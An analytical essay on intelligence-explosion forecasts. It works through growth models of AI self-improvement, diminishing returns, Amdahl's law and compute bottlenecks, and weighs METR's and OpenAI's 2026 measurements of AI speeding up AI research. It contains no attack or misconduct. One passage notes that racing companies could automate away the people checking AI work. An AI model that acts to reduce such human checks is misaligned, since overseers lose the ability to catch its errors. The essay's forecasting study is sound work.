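The computer scientist Aaron Roth thought that an intelligence explosion would largely have to be exponential to pose an existential risk. After reading introductions to AI risk, he saw the possibility of exponential growth as the main reason to work on the problem while superintelligence still seemed far away. He then built a simple model in which growth stopped being exponential as soon as research had diminishing returns, and suggested that the argument for acting early was weaker than it looked.

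Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that few AI safety advocates believe in an exponential explosion. He said they more often expect growth to be faster than exponential until it runs into limits on energy and raw materials. He added that the long history of technology looks more like a hyperbola than an exponential. He thought that if diminishing returns meant AI needed ever more machines to keep accelerating, the process might take years instead of weeks, but the problem would not be much less urgent.

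The reply corrects Roth's picture of what safety advocates think, but it doesn't show that slower growth would be dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially is unlikely to be persuaded by hearing that safety advocates expect even faster improvement. Another commenter's answer to Roth is more useful here because it doesn't assume exponential growth. The commenter argued that making AI safe is hard, nobody knows how long it will take, and there may not be much warning before superintelligence becomes possible.

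Other people worried about AI have since made forecasts that depend much less on an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. According to the paper, this is likely even if AI systems do not improve themselves in a feedback loop, computing power for AI soon stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

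The philosopher Will MacAskill likewise expects a fairly muted explosion. In a response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would bring three to five years of progress in one year, rather than ten or more. He still expects "massive acceleration", which he regards as the key challenge. At that pace, researchers might have one year to solve a safety problem that they would now have five years to solve, unless AI sped up safety work as much as everything else.

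## Diminishing returns to self-improvement

When an AI system helps to build a better one, the next round of research starts with a better researcher, but it may also start with a harder problem because the easy improvements have already been made. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that chipmaking has had a loop of this kind for decades, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". How fast the loop goes depends on how much each round of research yields and how much more research the improved system can then do.

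### Roth's model

Aaron Roth, the computer scientist who doubted the case for acting early, used about the simplest model that covers both. R is the total amount of research done so far, and I is the system's intelligence:

dR/dt = I

I = f(R)

Research accumulates at a rate set by intelligence, and intelligence depends on accumulated research. Everything then turns on the function f.

If f(R) = R, each unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence, however much research came before it. Research then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. Roth also ran the model in discrete steps. With this f, intelligence doubles at every step, and after 1,000 steps its value has more than 300 digits.

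Now suppose f(R) = √R, so that doubling intelligence takes four times as much research. The equation becomes dR/dt = √R. Starting from almost nothing, its solution is R = t²/4, because t/2 is both the rate of change and the square root of t²/4. Intelligence is therefore t/2. It grows at a constant rate because the system does more research every year, but each unit of research helps proportionally less.

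If f(R) = ∛R, the research loses its value faster than the system speeds up. The solution is R = (2t/3)^(3/2), so intelligence is √(2t/3), which grows as the square root of time. If f(R) = log R, intelligence grows much more slowly, because multiplying the research tenfold always adds the same fixed amount of intelligence. Roth ran this version for a million steps, and intelligence stayed below 17.

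| f(R) | How research grows | How intelligence grows | r for intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 1/(T − t) | 1/(T − t)² | 3/2 |
| R | eᵗ | eᵗ | 1 |
| R^(2/3) | t³ | t² | 1/2 |
| √R | t² | t | 0 |
| R^(1/3) | t^(3/2) | √t | −1 |
| log R | t log t | roughly log t | no fixed r |

The last column expresses Roth's cases in terms of the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is intelligence. If f(R) = Rᵃ, then r = 2 − 1/a.

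Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI research to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. Growth is slower than exponential if a is even slightly below 1, and singular if a is slightly above 1.

The mathematics is right, but two of the assumptions matter a lot. One is the length of a step, which is not specified in the model. If a step took a second, the logarithmic system would reach 16.6 in less than twelve days, but would then take nearly 12,000 years to reach 30.

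The other is that f(R) = R is the natural way to picture research without diminishing returns. Paul Christiano objected that a clever trick is at least as likely to raise efficiency by 10% as to add a fixed amount to it. If every discovery raises intelligence by 10%, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and growth is singular. Roth was responding to such a story, in which an AI starts out making forty breakthroughs a year and each one speeds it up by 10%. The first breakthrough takes nine days, the next a little over eight, and the infinite series adds up to about 100 days. This is much faster than exponential growth, although the story described it as exponential.

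### The same equation with two answers

In a Princeton CITP post, Ed Felten modeled the rate of improvement as the logarithm of intelligence and found that intelligence would grow as T log T, slightly faster than linear. Roth's last case looks similar, but there intelligence grows roughly as log T, which is almost flat.

Roth's logarithmic case and Felten's model use the same equation, dR/dt = log R, but they define intelligence differently. Roth treats R as accumulated research and log R as the machine's intelligence. Felten calls R itself intelligence, and log R the machine's performance at designing other machines. After a million steps, R is about 15.5 million, so the machine's intelligence is 15.5 million by Felten's definition and 16.6 by Roth's.

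One reader of Roth's post thought that accumulated research might be a better measure of what a system can do, because a system with a lot of concrete knowledge can do a lot. Roth's "intelligence" would then be the rate at which abilities grow. Abilities would grow as t² in the square-root case and slightly faster than linearly even in the logarithmic case. Roth's model can therefore support "almost no progress" or "faster than linear progress", depending on whether intelligence or accumulated research would make AI dangerous.

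### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Economists have a more flexible version, which separates two reasons why research might disappoint. Ord takes it from the work of the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1/2, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

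If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is always slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which technology had made possible.

AI researchers could multiply much faster than people. Suppose AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A stand for its computational efficiency. When A doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. The labour force is then L = C × A, where C is the amount of compute, and the equation becomes:

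dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, this is dA/dt = kAʳ again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential only if β equals λ exactly, so that the extra researchers just make up for the harder ideas. It is linear if β = 1 + λ. Another way to see it is through the time that A takes to double, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1/2, for example:

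| β | r | Each doubling takes | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.84 times as long as the last | singular |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same time | exponential |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | between linear and exponential |
| 1.5 | 0 | twice as long | linear |
| 2.5 | −1 | four times as long | slower than linear |

(Some papers on this subject use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, but they differ elsewhere. In the linear row above, the exponent is 0 and the ratio is 1/3.)

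Roth's power-law cases also fit this equation, with λ = 1 and β = 1/a. His case of "no diminishing returns" has β = 1, which means that each doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the one before. An economist would call that a severe case of ideas getting harder to find. If β is between 0 and 1, ideas get harder to find, but growth is still singular because the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. People who disagree about whether diminishing returns rule out an explosion may be defining diminishing returns differently.

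Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that both kinds of friction will be strong. It argues that adding agents and compute to a problem increases loss and repetition, which amounts to a low λ. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which amounts to a high β.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, expect a stronger loop. They add feedback between different fields of research, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. An earlier piece,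 Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration. This estimate is a judgement, since the answer depends on which of two uncertain numbers is larger.

Ord points out two limits of this approach. First, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same, so it leaves out research that makes AI more intelligent. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound. Second, because the equation is a power law, diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it, whereas real progress might hit a ceiling.

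### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad makes the most careful case that growth will fall short. He argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

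Thorstad draws on several fields for evidence that new ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, keeping up Moore's law (the doubling of hardware capacity every two years) took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad accepts that AI might handle a large stock of knowledge better than people do, but he says the basic difficulty lies in the problem itself, whoever works on it.

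Semiconductors are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but the figure for them is compatible with singular growth. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold rise in research means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. That research was done by humans, whose numbers don't double when transistor counts do. If each doubling of AI's efficiency needed 14% more research than the last but also supplied twice as many AI researchers, progress would speed up, unless the extra researchers mostly duplicated each other's work.

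Returns to research might be much less favourable in AI than in chips. The cost of developing a new drug, for example, rose more than fortyfold, and there are many fields where nobody would expect progress to match the chip industry's.

Thorstad's argument about computing power relies on work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computing brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. As the chess example showed, this result depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Thorstad's second argument doesn't use those scores. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That is a good reason not to equate intelligence with hardware, but it doesn't affect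 the efficiency model, which needs only the number of AI researchers to grow in proportion to efficiency.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he observed that Alan Turing differed fairly little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still did not design a computer. Both objections seem right, and the second applies to a lot of writing about self-improvement.

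Thorstad therefore concludes that nobody should place much confidence in the singularity hypothesis for now, though he doesn't claim that AI is safe. He argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe without an explosion has more to prove. Showing that AI could hack computers, manipulate people or misfire weapons would not be enough, he says, because even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

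### Replies to Thorstad

In comments on Harris (2024), a summary of the paper in *Summary*, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI pointed out that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. He said that anyone can overcome them on paper by assuming stronger growth elsewhere, and that he wanted a good argument that those assumptions are true.

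So his claim is about the burden of proof. People who cite him as showing that self-improvement must fizzle out are claiming more than he does.

Sevilla added that even weaker assumptions could lead to growth up to ten times as fast as in today's leading economies. Thorstad replied that this would be accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, rather than accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. The distinction is correct, but it shows how narrow a claim he is arguing against. If an economy's growth rose from 3% to 30% a year and stayed there, the economy would be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade, and the singularity hypothesis would still be false. In Thorstad's defence, Harris fairly pointed out that automating most work would not by itself show that AI could overpower people.

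Another commenter, RobertM, argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, so it would be odd if the room for improvement ran out just above human level. This is some reason to expect that self-improvement could continue well past human level, but it gives little indication of how long that would take.

In the comments on an earlier *Summary* by Nicholas Kruus, one reader questioned why growth would have to be "sustained", since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader answered that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, however long growth continued afterwards. The reader seems to be right about existential risk,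 which depends on whether growth lasts until AI reaches a dangerous level. That level could be far below the thousandfold superiority in Thorstad's definition.

### Is science linear?

François Chollet goes further than Thorstad and holds that self-improving systems in general advance linearly. His main example is science. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observes that the number of scientists has grown exponentially for centuries and that each discovery gives later scientists better tools. Yet he says physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

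Chollet built a small model to explain diminishing returns. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort. Each makes the combination of remaining discoveries that has the greatest total impact within that limit. On average the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet reads this as an exponential decline. If an AI's discoveries lost value in the same way, its total knowledge would approach a limit and its progress would fall towards zero.

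But these numbers don't fall exponentially. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's total, but the second achieves 39% of the first's total and the third 79% of the second's. If researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort, which is Roth's linear case, until they have done about a third of the work in the field. Square-root growth gives 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's figures. Under Chollet's model, an AI whose intelligence was proportional to its discoveries would therefore improve linearly for some time and stagnate only as the field ran out of discoveries. Chollet says he has no data for the model and tells readers to treat it as something from "a random blog".

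In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet cites a study by Michael Nielsen that asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. The total significance per decade was about flat in physics, biology and medicine. Chollet thinks this is because society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress at the pace people expect. That explanation rather undermines his argument, because progress that is linear due to people choosing how many scientists to pay for is a poor guide to a process in which each advance automatically supplies more researchers. He says his view is an intuition and that he isn't trying to prove anything.

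François Chollet wrote in an essay that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, and that recursively self-improving systems tend to show linear or S-shaped progress. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world economic output refutes this. Shortages of many inputs could have held the world economy back, but people have repeatedly found ways around them.

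The growth of world output refutes the general claim. It is weaker evidence about AI, because output has grown by only a few per cent a year in modern times, and part of that growth came from a growing population.

Chollet also compared self-improving AI with other feedback loops, such as robots that make better robots and empires that conquer more territory, none of which has exploded. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops differ enormously in speed. The chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, for example, is a feedback loop that runs far faster than people can think. This argument is better than the one about world output because it does not depend on the shape of the curve.

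Yudkowsky wrote of Chollet's claim that scientific progress had been linear, "I broadly agree with respect to recent history." He blamed human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified AI. He also noted that people have to educate every new scientist from scratch, while a computer's knowledge can be copied. But bureaucracy can't be the whole explanation. Chip companies competed fiercely throughout the period in which their research became eighteen times less productive, so some of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

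### Steps that only people can do

Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. He thought that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most.

Both guesses are instances of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. Let h be the share of the original time that goes on steps which don't get faster, and let the other steps become s times as fast. Then:

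overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a fraction h of the work can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most 1/h times faster, however much the rest speeds up. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic when he says that if nine tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 amounts to assuming that about 2% of the work would stay as slow as before.

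Suppose the slow steps are those that only people can do, and AI does everything else a thousand times faster than people would.

| Share of the work only people can do | Overall speed-up | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| none | 1,000 | no limit |

While people still do 10% of the work, making AI a million times faster instead of a thousand would barely change the total time research takes. The feedback loop then almost stops working, because better AI no longer speeds up research noticeably. If the division of work between people and AI stays fixed, progress follows the same curve as before at about ten times the pace.

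The loop resumes if AI takes over the remaining steps. In the table, going from 1% human work to none makes research eleven times faster, even though the AI itself is no faster. One reader of Roth's post saw this as the main argument for a sudden takeoff, since it holds whether or not AI research has diminishing returns. The reader also gave the standard objection that the last tenth of a job often takes nine tenths of the work, so the human share might shrink slowly, spreading the speed-up over years.

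Ord describes a path on which progress is at first exponential, at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of self-improvement gets faster, approaching machine speed, and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential for a while. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a new and much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. A few years of data from the super-exponential period could make a singularity look certain, while data from either side of it would look like ordinary exponential growth.

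Bottlenecks other than people would remain, such as compute for experiments and data for training. How much they matter depends partly on whether one input can replace another. A commenter on Harris argued that a team short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use spare compute to generate more. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds no data shortages severe enough to stop progress from accelerating, though it expects shortages to slow it. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over tasks fast enough. None of this works if an essential step takes a fixed amount of time, because then Amdahl's limit applies in full.

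Amdahl's law is therefore good evidence against an explosion while people remain essential to research, but much weaker evidence that this period will be safe or that it will last. A tenfold limit still allows a decade of progress in a year. As AI gets faster, the human steps also take up a larger share of the time. In the row where people do 1% of the original work, that 1% takes up 91% of the remaining time, so a company in a race would have a strong reason to automate it next, even if some of it was people checking the AI's work.

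## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fizzles out depends on a few numbers that researchers have tried to measure. The history of software gives some idea of how quickly improvements get harder to find. More recently, AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models help with research, and one company has let outsiders in to check.

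### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI that can do every part of AI research but has a fixed amount of hardware. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, meaning how many times software quality doubles each time total research doubles. This is the exponent a in Roth's model, so growth is exponential if a is 1, singular if a is above 1, and slower than exponential if a is below 1.

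Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. In image recognition, for example, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
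| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's estimates, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be below or above 1. The last row is their own rough calculation, which divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They warn readers not to rely on it. No row covers language models, though unpublished work at Epoch suggested that their returns were at least as high as those in image recognition.

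The paper then adjusts these figures by judgement. It estimates that improvements made after a model's main training could double the returns, and that new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double them again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers that guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more compute for experiments every year and the AI in this scenario would not. These adjustments change the answer about as much as the data do. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which a singularity can arrive within six years, needs the same kind of numbers and so has much of the same uncertainty.

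A range of 0.5 to 2 covers outcomes from linear growth to a singularity. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that the enormous number of AI researchers that existing hardware could run might cut the doubling time to a month or two. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

| Returns | Each doubling takes | Software after one year | Kind of growth |
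|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 13 times better | linear |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 46 times better | between linear and exponential |
| 1 | the same time | 4,096 times better | exponential |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | infinite after 5.6 months | singular |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | infinite after 3.4 months | singular |

Even in the linear row, software gets 13 times better in the first year, compared with four times at today's pace. If today's exponential growth continued, it would take about two and a half years to catch up with the linear case. Eth and Davidson call any outcome with returns below 1 a "fizzle", but they note that progress in a fizzle could still be fast for a while, at a time when AI could already do AI research by itself.

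The table leaves out the time needed to train each new model, which is months for a leading one. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, the short doublings in the lower rows would be impossible. The paper suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, a thirtyfold gain could make the next run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a bigger model. The paper concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, but calls the question open.

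### If compute is scarce

Testing an idea about AI usually means training a model, which takes compute. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more hardware, most of them might be waiting to run experiments.

How bad this would be depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose research output is (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where C is compute, L is labour, and p describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists call 1/(1 − p) the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how output changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

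| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work impossible to speed up. If the elasticity is that low, a software explosion cannot happen on fixed hardware.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. Compute and labour replaced each other easily when the model counted all of a company's research compute, but hardly at all when it counted how many experiments that compute could run at the scale of the best current models. Over that decade, the companies became able to run far more small experiments,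 but the best models also grew, so the number of full-sized experiments they could run did not increase as much.

The two versions differ over whether researchers can learn from small experiments what they would learn from large ones, and more data of the same kind would not settle that. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to think that they often can. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch bugs before an experiment started, choose more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. On the other hand, some methods may work only at a scale that nobody has tried yet. Researchers with fixed hardware would also miss the easy discoveries that past researchers found each time they reached a new scale.

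### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

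The public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mostly from scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

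METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot properly check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up.

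The estimate depends less on the choice of scale than most measurements of AI progress do. If a curve suddenly becomes twice as steep, its slope also doubles at that moment on any other smooth scale, including a logarithmic one. This is exact only at the break itself, and METR compares averages over many months, but a doubling would still be hard to explain as an effect of the index.

The cause of the break is much less clear. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores had a very similar break in 2024. Progress there became about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by extensive trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for that speedup, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no break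 in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Progress at the frontier of AI has not doubled in speed twice, which would have made it four times as fast. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

Epoch AI also finds that progress clearly accelerated when reasoning models arrived, but warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before.

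These objections weaken but don't refute the case that AI caused a doubling. METR saw evidence that its critics haven't, including measures of progress at intermediate stages and estimates of how fast algorithms were improving. Its conclusion also allows for a slower start driven by other factors, with AI becoming the main cause later. But the public data alone aren't enough to establish whether AI caused the doubling. Either way, scores rose in roughly a straight line before the break and have risen in a steeper one since, which is accelerated growth in Thorstad's sense, but not yet accelerating growth.

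### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version of the report.

Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI has not sped up, so better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that the search for better algorithms would have to go two to three times as fast. That search needs both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, so output rises with the square root of labour, as in the middle row of the table above. The company would then need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour.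 Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. She compares this to every researcher getting ten days for each day that passes outside.

The amount of labour needed depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, about three to six times the labour would be enough at first. If it is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only just double the pace of discovery. So if METR is right about how much AI has contributed, compute is probably less of a constraint than the bottom row of that table implies, at least for now.

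Cotra finds it reassuring that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but there are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, because of how it framed the questions, and because people generally find it hard to judge their own speed-up accurately.

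METR has had trouble measuring this by experiment too. In a study that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. METR began a larger experiment that August with newer tools, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) says that the new data are an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so the people and tasks left in the experiment were no longer typical. The 20% slowdown is a sound result about early 2025, but it is now far too old to be much evidence about research at Anthropic.

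### What agents can finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on how often its AI agents complete a piece of research work without human help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts tasks by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
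|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two measurements are too few to show what kind of curve the growth follows. A straight line through the figures for shorter tasks reaches 100% in early 2028, while another doubling over the next seven months would bring them to 92% in May 2027. The kinds of task also change over time, presumably because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and this could hide some of the progress.

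The average also covers large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. By Amdahl's law, the second figure matters more to how fast the whole process can go. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes people as still central to AI development, and that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were running up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

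Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of coding agents has risen 900% since July and that each person produces about eight times as many lines of code, but that the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. The commenter argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind.

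This is what we would expect if compute for experiments had become the scarce input, but also if researchers used the agents to design fewer and better experiments, or to run bigger ones. The chart therefore can't settle the argument about elasticity, but it is a good reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of research.

Completing tasks is also different from choosing the right ones. The six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic could not yet, fully on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But according to Bot Mutiny, researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting this could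 soon change.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, notes that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. Most of these measurements don't separate the two. If the procedure for improving the agent stays the same, each round may add a similar amount, or less and less. Evidence that the process is self-reinforcing would have to show that a better model makes the next round of improvement larger or quicker than the last. Nobody has published such a measurement for a whole AI company. METR's study comes closest, and it has found one change of pace so far.

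### Friction or compounding

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes Interconnects, expected in March 2026 that progress would look "more linear than exponential when we reflect back". He agrees that AI has become central to building AI, but thinks friction will keep this feedback loop from taking off.

One kind of friction is that AI does best when it has a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement a few years ago about software for designing neural networks automatically, which never changed how he worked.

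Lambert also doubts that companies can use huge numbers of agents well. A researcher with three or four agents gets a lot more done, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to come up with the same ideas. People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly.

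Later evidence supports much of this. The gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's figures is the unevenness he describes, and the flat number of experiments per researcher looks like the saturation he predicts. METR's result fits his view less well if AI did cause most of the speed-up, but it doesn't contradict him, since progress along a steeper straight line is still linear. His argument about running out of tasks is weaker than the others because it assumes that people will assign the work, and companies are trying to automate thinking of tasks.

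Although Lambert rules out a fast takeoff, he expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and thinks AI could soon be able to replace most people who work remotely. His argument also doesn't limit how steep linear progress can be.

Cotra expects the speed-up to compound because better models will speed up researchers even more, which will produce better models sooner. She calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar view and quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration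 over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

People who follow the subject closely had not expected AI to speed up AI research this much. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a reason to take forecasts of fast progress more seriously, but it also shows how poor the forecasts have been.

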